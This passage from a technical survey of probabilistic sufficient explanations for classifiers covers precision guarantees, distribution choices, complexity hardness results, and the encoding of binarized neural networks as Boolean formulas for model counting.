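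Checking that a set of 30 features is locally minimal requires computing 30 precision values, while checking that it is subset-minimal can require more than a billion, one for each proper subset. Most practical methods therefore aim for local minimality. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove that greedy deletion does not always reach a subset-minimal set for a single decision, but always does when precision is averaged over all inputs.

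In practice, the difference may be small. Izza and colleagues cite earlier experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of the approximate explanations were subset-minimal. They also compared their own explanations with the smallest ones for trees trained on eight data sets, at T = 0.9. The average lengths never differed by more than 0.2 features. On one data set, their explanations were slightly shorter than the smallest (5.3 features against 5.4), probably because the researchers estimated precision by sampling and accepted some sets with precision just below the threshold. These results are for trees, for which exact methods can find the smallest explanation, and don't show how close locally minimal explanations come to the smallest for neural networks.

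### Precision and confidence

For most networks, exact precision takes too long to compute, so algorithms estimate it with the help of random choices. Their guarantees then contain two different probabilities. Izza and colleagues state theirs as

Pr[ prec(S) ≥ T − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Precision is a probability over inputs and depends only on the network, the input x, the set S and the distribution D. The *confidence* 1 − δ is a probability over the random numbers the algorithm draws. The *tolerance* ε is how far the precision of the returned set may fall below the threshold.

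Take a refused loan application, with T = 0.9, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Suppose the algorithm returns the set {income, debt}. This sentence states the guarantee correctly:

*With probability at least 99% over its own random choices, the algorithm returns a set S such that the network refuses at least 85% of the applications, drawn from D, that agree with this one on S.*

This sentence confuses the two probabilities:

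*We can be 99% sure that the network will refuse any other application with the same income and debt.*

Even when the algorithm works as intended, the network may approve up to 15% of the matching applications. Running the algorithm for longer can raise the confidence to 99.99% but does not make the exceptions rarer. An exact algorithm would have ε = 0 and δ = 0, and the network could still approve 10% of the matching applications.

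If a bank used these settings to explain 1,000 refusals, it should expect up to 10 of the sets to have a precision below 0.85, and the algorithm's output would not show which ones.

The guarantee also does not cover minimality. If a precision estimate is slightly too low, the algorithm keeps a feature it could have removed. Bassan and colleagues list guaranteeing minimality with estimated precision values as an open problem.

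A network's output score is separate from both precision and confidence. When precision is calculated, an application refused with a score of 0.51 counts the same as one refused with a score of 0.99.

### Where the free features get their values

An exact sufficient reason holds for every input, so it needs no distribution, but a precision below 1 depends on the distribution D and can be quite different under another. For the neuron, suppose that x2 equals 1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5 and the other two features are unchanged. When x3 = 1, the output is 0 only if x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, and the probability of that rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The precision of {3} therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.55. At T = 0.7, {3} no longer qualifies, and the smallest explanation is {1,3}.

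In general, if the new distribution makes each matching input at most R times as likely as the old one did, it makes the exceptions at most R times as likely too. In this case R is 1.8, and 1.8 × 0.25 is exactly 0.45. For images, R can be so large that this limit is useless.

Under the *uniform* distribution, which both Wäldchen and colleagues and Izza and colleagues use, precision can be computed by counting inputs. A slightly more general distribution keeps the features *independent* but gives each its own probabilities, such as the 0.9 for x2. It can match how often each value occurs in the data, but not which values tend to occur together.

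Koriche and colleagues treat the features as independent and concentrate the inputs around x. The probability of an input z is proportional to e^(−σd), where d is the number of Boolean features on which z differs from x. Each free feature then keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), which is 1/2 at σ = 0 (the uniform distribution) and about 0.88 at σ = 2. A large σ has much the same effect as a small radius in a distance-restricted explanation, in that even the empty set can reach the threshold.

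A third approach *restricts* the free features to valid combinations. Precision is then the share of valid matching inputs that keep the class. Suppose x2 = 1 is possible only when x1 = 1, as when course 1 is a prerequisite for course 2. Then (0,1,1), the only input that matches {3} but changes the class, cannot occur, so the precision of {3} rises to 1. If invalid inputs counted as changes of class, the precision would stay at 0.75. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* makes a similar point about exact explanations, which are longest if invalid inputs count as negative and shortest if they are excluded.

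An exact explanation stays valid when inputs are excluded, but a probabilistic explanation can lose precision. If x2 = 0 and x3 = 1 could never occur together, {3} would lose two inputs that keep the output at 1, and its precision would drop from 0.75 to 0.5.

| Distribution for the neuron at (1,1,1) | prec of the empty set | prec({3}) | prec({2,3}) | Smallest set at T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
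| uniform | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.50 | {3} |
| x2 = 1 with probability 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.50 | {1,3} |
| concentrated around x, σ = 2 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.88 | empty set |
| x2 = 1 possible only if x1 = 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | {3} |

Simple rules can describe valid course choices but not valid photographs. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) add a detector, a second classifier that decides whether an input resembles the data, and count only the inputs it accepts. The detector may have to be more complex than the original classifier. For example, it is easy to tell images of 0 from images of 1, but harder to tell images of either digit from all other images. They prove that the difficulty of computing an explanation then depends mainly on the detector, so adding one can make an easily explained decision hard to explain.

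An *empirical* distribution draws inputs from a data set, which avoids modelling. The precision of S is then the share of matching records that receive the class f(x). This captures every dependence between the features in the data, but works only if enough records match. A few dozen pixels may match no image in the data except x itself, in which case their precision is 1 regardless of what the network computes.

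### A learned distribution

The main objection to the uniform distribution is that it tests a network on inputs it will never receive. If an explanation fixes 10 of 784 pixels and the rest are black or white at random, nearly every matching image is noise. A precision of 0.99 then means the network keeps its output on 99% of the matching images. So few of these are real digits that the network could change its output on every real digit without visibly affecting the precision. Training also gives no reason to expect sensible outputs on noise.

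Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, respond by learning D from data. They need a model that can fill in the free features realistically given the fixed ones, but this calculation is itself intractable for most models of data. So they use a *probabilistic circuit*, a graph that builds a distribution from simple parts. Its product nodes multiply distributions over separate groups of features, and its sum nodes take weighted averages of distributions over the same features. This structure lets them compute the probability of any partial input in time proportional to the size of the circuit.

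A small circuit for the neuron could have one sum node with two equally weighted branches. x1 and x2 each equal 1 with probability 0.9 in the first branch and 0.1 in the second, while x3 equals 1 with probability 0.5 in both. Each feature on its own still equals 1 half the time, as in the uniform distribution, but x1 and x2 now tend to agree. This raises the precision of {3} from 0.75 to 0.91. It also raises the precision of {2,3} from 0.5 to 0.82, because x2 = 1 increases the weight of the first branch to 0.9, where x1 is likely to equal 1.

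Wang and colleagues call precision under D the "same-decision probability". Computing it exactly remains hard even with a simple circuit, so they maximise the average score instead. Let s(z) be the classifier's score, and suppose it outputs the class of x when s(z) is at least t. Let E(S) be the average score over the inputs that agree with x on S, and U an upper limit on those scores. Inputs that keep the class contribute at most U to the average, and the others contribute less than t. The average is therefore less than U·prec(S) + t·(1 − prec(S)), and rearranging gives

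prec(S) > ( E(S) − t ) / ( U − t ).

With t = 0.5 and U = 1, an average score of 0.95 guarantees a precision above 0.9. An average score of 0.6 guarantees only 0.2, although the true precision may be much higher. Unlike precision, the average score also depends on how far the scores are from the decision threshold.

The algorithm starts with the empty set of features. At each size, it keeps a fixed number of the best candidate sets and extends each by one feature, up to a maximum size. Among sets with equal average scores, it prefers the one whose values are most common in the data. This search is a heuristic and may miss the best set, but the lower bound holds for any set it returns.

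The method was tested on decision forests, which add up the scores of many decision trees. One forest distinguished handwritten 3s from 5s. Precision was estimated by drawing 10,000 images from the circuit for each explanation, then averaged over 50 test images. Explanations of 10 pixels had an average precision of 0.99. Explanations of 30 pixels reached 1.00 after rounding and took 347 seconds each on 16 processor threads. On a data set of census records with 11 features, exact explanations had 4.3 features on average. Two features were enough for an average precision of 0.95, though some of the two-feature explanations fell below that.

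They also ran Anchors, the sampling method from the previous section, with a target precision of 0.95. On the digits, its explanations had an average precision of only 0.66 under the circuit, while their own explanations of the same size reached 0.86. They call Anchors overconfident. But Anchors measures precision on its own random changes to the image, and it may still have met its target under that distribution. The result shows that a precision measured under one distribution may not carry over to another. On the census records, where both methods chose about two features, Anchors did slightly better, with 0.98 against 0.97.

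### What a learned distribution costs

The guarantee now depends on how accurately the circuit models the data. If the circuit assigns too little probability to some group of applicants, the precision will be wrong for explanations that matter to that group, and the calculation will not reveal the error. Circuits are also less flexible than other models of data. According to *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026), some distributions that other models can represent compactly require a circuit of exponential size.

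The classifier also has to be compatible with the circuit. A decision forest is, because each tree reaches one of its leaves through a short list of feature tests. The circuit gives the probability of each leaf, and the average score is the sum of the leaf values weighted by these probabilities. Most other pairs of classifier and distribution have no such shortcut. Khosravi, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions*, note that the average is NP-hard to compute even for logistic regression, which amounts to a single neuron with a smooth output, under one of the simplest distributions with dependent features. They give an efficient exact algorithm for a special type of regression circuit, provided that it splits the features in the same way as the circuit for the data.

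An ordinary neural network does not have this structure, since each hidden neuron can combine all the features. Wang and colleagues did not apply their method to neural networks, and its exact calculation does not transfer to them directly. The circuit can still generate 10,000 random inputs that match a given explanation in about a second, and any classifier can then label them. This would give an estimate of the network's precision on realistic inputs, with a tolerance and a confidence, instead of the exact average score.

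Wäldchen and colleagues object to realistic distributions for a different reason. Suppose a faulty network labels a photograph "boat" because it recognises water. If every boat in the data is on water, then fixing the boat's pixels and drawing the rest from a realistic distribution puts water around the boat, and the network keeps its output. The boat then looks like the reason for the decision, which hides the fault. If the remaining pixels are filled in without regard to what usually surrounds a boat, the output stays the same only when the water is fixed.

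The neuron can show the same effect if we add a fourth feature that it ignores but that equals x3 in 95% of the data, and the other features are independent. When x1 = 1 and x4 = 1, x3 is also 1 with probability 0.95, so {1,4} has a precision of 0.95 even though x4 has no influence on the output. Under the uniform distribution, the precision of {1,4} is 0.5, the same as that of {1}. A bank that wants to know how often a decision would be repeated among real applicants needs the realistic distribution, but that distribution could mislead an auditor who wants to know which features the network uses.

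## Why short probabilistic explanations are hard to find

Lowering the threshold T below 1 makes explanations shorter but, for two separate reasons, makes the shortest one harder to find.

One reason short probabilistic explanations are hard to find is the number of possible feature sets. With n features there are 2ⁿ sets, and a 784-pixel image has about 2 × 10²² sets of exactly ten pixels. Adding a feature can lower precision, so when a set fails the precision threshold, an algorithm can't rule out its subsets.

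Computing precision is also hard, even for a single set. If ten pixels of a 784-pixel black-and-white image keep their values, 2⁷⁷⁴ images match them, and precision is the share of these on which the network keeps its output. A single counterexample is enough to reject a set at T = 1, but when T is below 1, the algorithm has to determine whether the share of counterexamples is too large.

Some classifiers have only one of these problems. For a decision tree, precision is easy to compute but the search is hard, and for a single neuron the reverse is true. Neural networks in general have both problems.

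### The classes PP and NP^PP

The class *PP* describes the difficulty of counting. A typical PP problem is deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a given formula. In general, a yes-or-no problem is in PP if some randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers "yes" with probability above 1/2 exactly when "yes" is correct. For the majority problem, the algorithm can draw one random assignment and answer "yes" if that assignment satisfies the formula.

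This is less useful than it sounds, because the probability may be only just above 1/2. With 50 variables, the satisfying assignments can outnumber the others by two out of 2⁵⁰, and detecting such a small majority by random sampling takes on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ samples.

PP is closely related to *#P*, the class of functions that count solutions, such as the number of assignments that satisfy a formula. A polynomial-time algorithm for either class would give one for the other. Toda's theorem, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow mentions in the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), implies that such an algorithm would also give one for every problem in NP and in the polynomial hierarchy, the classes built on top of NP.

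*NP^PP* combines searching with counting. As in NP, every "yes" answer has a short certificate, but the algorithm that checks it may also call a subroutine that solves any PP problem in one step. For explanations, the certificate is a feature set S and the PP problem is to decide whether prec(S) ≥ T.

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that it is NP^PP-complete to decide, given a Boolean circuit f, an input x and a number k, whether some set of at most k features has precision at least T. This holds for any fixed T strictly between 0 and 1 under the uniform distribution. NP^PP-complete means that the problem is in NP^PP and that every other problem in NP^PP translates into it in polynomial time.

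A Boolean circuit is a function built from "and", "or" and "not" gates. Neural networks can reproduce these gates. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) equals "x1 and x2", and ReLU(1 − x1) equals "not x1". The hardness for circuits therefore also applies to ReLU networks, even if every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from *E-Maj-Sat*, the standard NP^PP-complete problem. Its input is a formula and a number m. The question is whether some assignment to the first m variables leaves the formula true for more than half of the assignments to the rest. Wäldchen and colleagues translate every such question into a question about explanations. They have to overcome three differences between the two problems:

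1. **Values.** E-Maj-Sat allows a free choice of 0 or 1 for each of the m variables, but an explanation can only keep a feature's value in x or free it. The proof therefore replaces each of these variables with two features, u, which is 0 in x, and v, which is 1 in x. Fixing u stands for choosing 0 and fixing v for choosing 1. If u and v disagree in any pair, an extra random bit decides whether to flip the output. Those inputs then give the output 1 exactly half the time, so they cannot tip the majority.
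2. **Positions.** E-Maj-Sat specifies which variables to set, but an explanation can use any features. The proof gives each permitted feature a partner that is 1 in x, and the output can be 1 only if, in every pair, the feature has its value in x or the partner is 1. A pair with neither member fixed passes with probability 3/4, and three such pairs pass together with probability 27/64, which is less than half. A set must therefore spend all but at most two of its k choices on different pairs. To make the leftover choices useless, the proof replaces every other variable with the parity of three features, which stays random when only two of them are fixed.
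3. **Threshold.** E-Maj-Sat asks for more than half, but an explanation needs at least T. To raise the threshold, the proof joins the function by "or" to an independent formula that is true with a suitable probability. For T = 0.9 this probability is just under 0.8, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. To lower the threshold, it uses "and" instead.

The formula "a or r", where a is the variable to choose, illustrates how the pairs of features work. Choosing a = 1 solves the original problem because it makes the formula true for both values of r, while a = 0 makes it true for only one, which is not a majority. After the translation, fixing v (the choice a = 1) gives the output 1 with probability 3/4, which exceeds one half, while fixing u (the choice a = 0) gives it with probability exactly 1/2.

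### With a gap, sampling replaces counting

Counting is hard because a set's precision can be extremely close to T, but few users who asked for a precision of 0.9 would mind getting 0.8999999. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore also study a version of the problem with a gap γ. The algorithm must answer "yes" if some set of at most k features has precision at least T, and "no" if every such set has precision below T − γ. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

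The algorithm can now check a set S by drawing random inputs that agree with x on S, running the network on them and testing whether the fraction given the same class as x is at least T − γ/2. For γ = 0.1, 220 inputs are enough for a correct answer with probability at least 2/3, regardless of the number of features. Repeating the test and taking the majority answer makes the probability of error as small as desired.

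*BPP* is the class of problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an error probability of at most 1/3. The gap version is in NP^BPP because an algorithm can check the certificate by sampling. Most complexity theorists expect that BPP equals P, which would make NP^BPP equal to NP.

Searching for a small set is still hard even if a nearly smallest one is acceptable. Returning all n features always meets the threshold, and the result is at most n times as large as necessary. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for any α > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor n^(1−α) of the smallest unless P = NP, so in the worst case a fast algorithm can guarantee hardly anything better than returning the whole input. This also holds with the gap.

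The proof turns a satisfiability problem into a network with either a very small explanation or only huge ones. Take a formula with ten variables, T = 0.9 and γ = 0.1:

- Replace each variable with the "and" of seven new features, all equal to 1 in x. Fixing all seven sets the variable to 1, and freeing them sets it to 0 with probability 127/128.
- Join the result by "or" to the "and" of a million more features, which are also all 1 in x.

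If the formula is satisfiable, an explanation can fix the features of the variables that have to be 1 and free the rest. It then fixes at most 70 features and has a precision of at least 1 − 10/128, or about 0.92. If the formula is not satisfiable, only the million extra features can produce the output 1. Freeing even one of them cuts the precision to 1/2 or less, so an explanation must fix them all. An algorithm that always found an explanation at most 10,000 times the size of the smallest one would therefore show whether the formula is satisfiable.

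A formula with ten variables is easy to check directly, but the same construction works for formulas with thousands. It relies on extra features being able to lower precision, which happens because fixing the seven features of a variable that should be 0 makes the assignment wrong. The theorem describes how the guarantee must worsen as n grows, but it sets no limit for any particular image size.

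### Decision trees

In a decision tree, a leaf that is compatible with the fixed features and whose path tests j free features has probability 2^(−j) under the uniform distribution. The precision is the sum of these probabilities over the leaves with the right class, so it can be computed without counting inputs.

Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that, for any fixed threshold T, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest set for every tree unless P = NP.

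Even a subset-minimal set is hard to find if the user supplies T along with the tree, though at T = 1 simple deletion finds one quickly. To get beyond a locally minimal set when T is below 1, deletion would have to determine whether some much smaller set inside the current one is at least as precise. Arenas and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard. They leave open whether subset-minimal sets are also hard to find for a single fixed T below 1.

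Two restrictions on the tree make small sets easier to find. If each subtree shares only a bounded number of features with the rest of the tree, an algorithm can work upwards from the leaves and find a smallest set in polynomial time. If the tree is *monotone*, meaning that changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0, every locally minimal set is also subset-minimal, so deletion finds a subset-minimal set.

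*Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) shows that approximation is about as hard for trees as for circuits. For any small ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish trees where n^ε features reach precision 1 − ε from trees where even precision ε takes at least n − n^ε features. The proof needs a new idea because a tree's satisfiability is easy to decide by looking for a leaf labelled 1. Kozachinskiy builds a tree that picks a clause of a formula at random and tests it, then combines many independent copies to widen a small difference in precision. The resulting tree is larger than any polynomial in the size of the formula, so the result needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that no algorithm solves SAT in *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning 2^((log n)^c) for some constant c.

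### Single neurons

For a single neuron with a threshold, also called a linear model, computing precision exactly is #P-hard, because it requires counting the combinations of free features whose weights add up to enough to reach the threshold. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, deduce that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the size of the smallest set unless every function in #P can also be computed in polynomial time.

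But choosing the features is easy. Under the uniform distribution, give feature i the score

s_i = w_i · (2x_i − 1) · (2f(x) − 1),

where w_i is its weight. The score is positive if the feature's value supports the output and negative if it counts against it. For every k, the k features with the highest scores have the highest precision of any k features. In the neuron from the first section, the weights are 1, −1 and 2, and at (1,1,1) these are also the scores. Adding features in the order 3, 1, 2 gives precisions of 3/8, 3/4, 1 and 1, starting from the empty set. The smallest explanation at any threshold is the first set in this sequence to reach it.

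An algorithm therefore has only n + 1 candidate sets, and their precision never falls as they grow. Binary search can find the smallest set whose precision reaches the threshold T after estimating about log₂ n precisions by sampling. This can fail if a tested set's precision is very close to T, because the estimate may then fall on the wrong side of T. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid this by replacing T with a threshold T* drawn at random between T − ε and T + ε, which is unlikely to be that close to any of the few precisions tested.

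With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a smallest explanation at the threshold T*, which may differ from T by up to ε. The relaxation therefore affects only the threshold, not the size of the explanation at T*. The running time is proportional to n/(ε²δ²), up to logarithmic factors.

Drawing T* between T and T + ε guarantees a precision of at least T, which a bank may require, but the set may be larger than the smallest one at T. A customer who cares most about brevity may prefer a T* drawn between T − ε and T, because the set is then no larger than the smallest one at T, although its precision may fall short of T by up to ε.

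Accepting slightly less than full precision can make an explanation much shorter. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 features, one with weight 1,000 and the rest with weight 1, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum is at least 1,250. If all features are 1, an exact explanation needs the heavy feature and 250 others, but the heavy feature alone has a precision above 0.999999.

The method is slow for small error probabilities. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe 500 features with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 as already computationally demanding. With these settings, their algorithm draws over a hundred million samples at each step of the search. The ranking by score also fails when features have different probabilities of being 1. A feature with a large weight may hardly ever change its value, so fixing it helps little.

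Relaxing the threshold in this way does not help for decision trees, because Kozachinskiy's result already allows for a wide gap in precision. The same is true of neural networks.

### The assumptions behind these results

Each result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only under an unproved assumption.

| Classifier | Task | No polynomial-time algorithm unless |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | smallest set at an exact threshold | P = PP |
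| Neural network | set within a factor n^(1−α) of the smallest, even with a gap | P = NP |
| Decision tree | smallest set at any fixed threshold | P = NP |
| Decision tree | subset-minimal set, with T as part of the input | P = NP |
| Decision tree | set within a factor n^(1−α) of the smallest, even with a gap | SAT has a quasi-polynomial algorithm |
| Single neuron | smallest set at an exact threshold | P = PP |

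The two results that depend on P ≠ PP also hold if P ≠ NP, because P = PP would imply P = NP. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, when Fortnow advised readers in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) not to expect AI to settle it soon. A month earlier, Anthropic had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proof shows that computing the permanent of a matrix, which is #P-complete, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. It does not settle whether P = PP, because an ordinary algorithm can also work on the individual bits of the numbers.

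A stronger assumption, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, was that every algorithm for 3-SAT (SAT with three variables per clause) needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that runs in time 2^O(n · log log n / √log n), apart from polynomial factors. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026). Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments.

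None of the results in the table depends on this hypothesis. The new running time doesn't contradict Kozachinskiy's assumption either, because its exponent grows almost as fast as n, while the exponent in a quasi-polynomial time grows only as a power of log n. But the hypothesis was the usual basis for more precise bounds, such as the claim that finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph takes roughly n^k steps. Any similar bound on finding k features that relied on the hypothesis has lost its support, although, as Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), such bounds may still be true.

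The refutation does not make explanations faster to compute. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Worst cases and trained networks

Worst-case hardness rules out a fast method that works for every network, but one may still do well on the networks people train. The proofs use artificial networks, each containing a satisfiability problem hidden behind blocks of features, and there is no obvious reason why training on digits or loan records would produce such a network.

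Nobody has turned this observation into a guarantee. Wäldchen and colleagues note that limiting depth or weight size would not exclude the hard cases, because networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights can represent them. They conclude that a guarantee would have to use the structure of the training data, which researchers don't yet understand well enough. Until they do, the paper concludes, users have to rely on heuristics tested by experiment. Another option is to explain the network's behaviour over all inputs instead, since some explanations of this kind are easier to compute.

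Experiments suggest that the search is sometimes feasible in practice. Arenas and colleagues translated the search for a smallest set in a decision tree into a SAT problem and reported that solvers can handle practical instances. For neural networks, Izza and colleagues used an algorithm to find short explanations on digit images, but their results don't show how much shorter the smallest explanations are.

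In practice, hardness therefore affects the size of an explanation more than its precision. If a heuristic returns 12 pixels, sampling can confirm that their precision is close to 0.99, but showing that no smaller set would do is much harder. If the empty set misses the threshold, the 12 pixels are at most 12 times as many as necessary. Testing all 307,720 sets of one or two pixels in a 784-pixel image could reduce that factor to 4 if they all miss the threshold too, apart from sampling error. Testing every set of five pixels would take another 2.4 trillion estimates.

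## Writing a network as a logical formula

Running a network gives its output for one input at a time, which is too slow for counting outputs over the 2⁷⁷⁴ images that match ten fixed pixels. A formula lets a program handle many inputs at once. The neuron from the first section outputs 1 exactly when "x3 and (x1 or not x2)" is true. Setting x3 = 0 makes this formula false for any values of x1 and x2, so one step determines the output for four of the eight inputs. *Model counting*, the task of finding how many assignments satisfy a formula, relies on steps like this.

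Random sampling is the main alternative, but it is inefficient for rare events. If one matching input in a billion changes the output, estimating their number takes billions of runs. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) give this as a reason to count with formulas instead in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*.

### Why binarized networks

Any network that runs on a computer works on finitely many bits, so a formula for it exists. But multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes thousands of logic gates, and even a small network does tens of thousands of multiplications. In a binarized network, every weight and neuron output is +1 or −1, so multiplying only keeps a value or flips its sign. Engineers developed these networks for phones and embedded devices, where one-bit weights save memory and time. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska,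 Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) translates them exactly into Boolean formulas, and later tools build on this translation.

Binarized networks also avoid rounding errors. Verifiers for ordinary networks usually treat the arithmetic as exact, although computers round each result. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker can exploit this difference to find counterexamples for networks verified as robust.

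### From a layer to a counting rule

Each neuron in a hidden layer takes inputs x_1, …, x_n, all +1 or −1, and applies three operations:

1. **Linear map.** It computes y = w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n + b, where each weight w_j is +1 or −1 and b is any real number.
2. **Batch normalisation.** It rescales the result to z = g·(y − m)/d + c. Here m and d are the mean and standard deviation of y during training, and training also sets g and c.
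3. **Sign.** It outputs +1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

Only the sign of z matters, so the three operations collapse into one inequality. If g is positive, z ≥ 0 holds exactly when

w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n ≥ m − b − c·d/g.

The right-hand side is a constant, usually a fraction, and the left-hand side is always a whole number, so rounding the constant up doesn't change when the inequality holds. For example, a whole number is at least 0.4 exactly when it is at least 1. If g is negative, the inequality changes direction and the constant rounds down. If g is 0, the neuron always gives the same output.

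The last step replaces +1 and −1 with true and false. A *literal* is a variable or its negation. For each input with weight +1, take the literal "x_j", and for each input with weight −1, take "not x_j". A true literal then adds 1 to the sum and a false one subtracts 1. If t of the n literals are true, the sum is t − (n − t) = 2t − n. With C for the rounded constant, the neuron is on exactly when

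t ≥ k, where k is (C + n)/2, rounded up.

Every hidden neuron, whatever its real-valued parameters, is on exactly when at least k of its literals are true.

### A small network with numbers

The neuron from the first section gives x3 a weight of 2, which a binarized neuron cannot do, but a binarized network with two hidden neurons computes the same function. The first hidden neuron, h1, has weights 1, −1 and 1, with b = 0.5, m = 0.3, d = 2, g = 0.5 and c = −0.15. The constant is 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.15 × 2/0.5 = 0.4, which rounds up to 1, so k = (1 + 3)/2 = 2. So h1 is on exactly when at least two of "x1", "not x2" and "x3" are true.

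At the input (1,1,1), two of these literals are true, so h1 should be on. In the original arithmetic, y = 1 − 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and z = 0.5 × 1.2/2 − 0.15 = 0.15, which is positive, so h1 is indeed on.

Let the second hidden neuron, h2, be on when at least one of "not x1", "x2" and "x3" is true, and let the network output 1 when both hidden neurons are on. The inputs (0,0,1), (1,0,0), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1) turn h1 on, and h2 is off only at (1,0,0). The network therefore outputs 1 at (0,0,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1), the same three inputs as in the first section.

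### Clauses, inequalities and native rules

Most SAT solvers and model counters accept only *clauses*, which are literals joined by "or", and require every clause to be true. The obvious translation of an at-least-k rule uses one clause for each minimal set of literals that would determine whether the rule holds. For a neuron with 25 inputs and k = 13, that takes more than ten million clauses.

Auxiliary variables make the translation much smaller. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues use a *sequential counter*, in which the variable r(i,j) means "at least j of the first i literals are true". The variable r(i,j) is true exactly when r(i−1,j) is true, or when literal i and r(i−1,j−1) are both true. Each definition takes four clauses. The neuron's output is r(n,k). The neuron with 25 inputs now needs about 325 auxiliary variables and 1,300 clauses.

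A *cardinality network* instead sorts the literals so that the true ones come first and then checks position k. Its size grows as n·(log k)² rather than n·k, but a smaller formula isn't always faster to solve. *Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints* (2026) compares both translations on benchmark formulas. In one series, sequential counters were more than three times as fast at size 1,500 but slower at size 2,000.

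*Pseudo-Boolean* inequalities, which add up literals with whole-number coefficients, need no auxiliary variables inside a neuron. Two of them express the rule for h1, counting a true literal as 1 and a false one as 0:

x1 + (not x2) + x3 + 2·(not h1) ≥ 2

x1 + (not x2) + x3 ≤ 1 + 2·h1

If h1 is on, the first constraint requires at least two true literals and the second is always satisfied. If h1 is off, the second allows at most one true literal and the first is always satisfied. Izza and colleagues chose this form for their digit networks because it was slightly faster than clauses in preliminary tests.

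A solver can also store the at-least-k rule itself and count its true and false literals. For example, if h1 is off and one of its three literals is true, the solver sets the other two to false. Jia and Rinard added support for such rules to an existing SAT solver and made it more than a hundred times faster on binarized networks.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared all three forms on 960 counting queries about binarized networks, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. An approximate counter finished 770 queries written as clauses. A pseudo-Boolean version, ApproxMC-PB, finished 816, and a version with native rules finished 868. Yang and Meel had developed ApproxMC-PB with binarized networks in mind (*Engineering an Efficient PB-XOR Solver*, 2021).

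Exact counters did worse. The one for clauses finished 424 queries. *Engineering an Exact Pseudo-Boolean Model Counter* (Yang and Meel, 2024) introduced the first exact counter for pseudo-Boolean formulas. That counter solved 1,513 benchmark instances, compared with 1,013 for the best earlier approach, but finished none of the 960 network queries.

### Adding the decision, the fixed features and the valid inputs

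The output layer computes one score per class, without a sign operation, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Comparing two classes gives another at-least-k rule, because the weights are again +1 or −1. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the hidden neurons that have the same weight in both and doubles those with opposite weights, so dividing the difference by 2 leaves a sum of literals.

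In the small network, suppose class 1 scores h1 + h2 and class 0 scores 1 − h1 − h2, where each hidden neuron is +1 or −1. The network predicts class 1 when h1 + h2 ≥ 1/2, which requires both neurons to be on. A new variable s records the result. With more than two classes, the formula needs one comparison between the predicted class and each other class.

The cancellation fails if batch normalisation scales the classes differently, so Jia and Rinard use one scale for all of them. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a small network was no less accurate with this restriction (55.2%) than without it (54.7%).

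Fixing a feature adds a clause with a single literal, such as "x3". Testing a different feature set changes only these clauses, so a program can translate the network once and reuse the result.

Further clauses exclude invalid inputs. If three bits store a feature with five categories, three of the eight bit patterns are meaningless, and a count that included them would be wrong. Greyscale pixels raise a similar problem. Jia and Rinard write a pixel with values from 0 to 3 as three bits and take the number of true bits as its value. Three patterns would then stand for the value 1, so they add clauses that force the true bits to come first, which leaves one pattern per value.

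Other constraints can limit the inputs to a neighbourhood of x. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues use one more counting rule to include only inputs that differ from x in at most half of the free features. They note that for some kinds of data, such as images, the set of valid inputs may be impossible to write as a formula.

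With N for the network's formula, F for the fixed features and V for the valid inputs, precision is a ratio of two counts:

prec(S) = #(N and F and V and "the class is f(x)") / #(N and F and V).

For the small network with x3 fixed at 1, the counts are 3 and 4, which gives the precision of 3/4 found earlier. If every input is valid, the denominator is the number of combinations of values for the free features, so only the numerator needs a model counter.

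### How auxiliary variables can spoil a count

A model counter counts satisfying assignments to all the variables, but computing precision requires the number of *inputs*. These counts differ if one input extends to several satisfying assignments.

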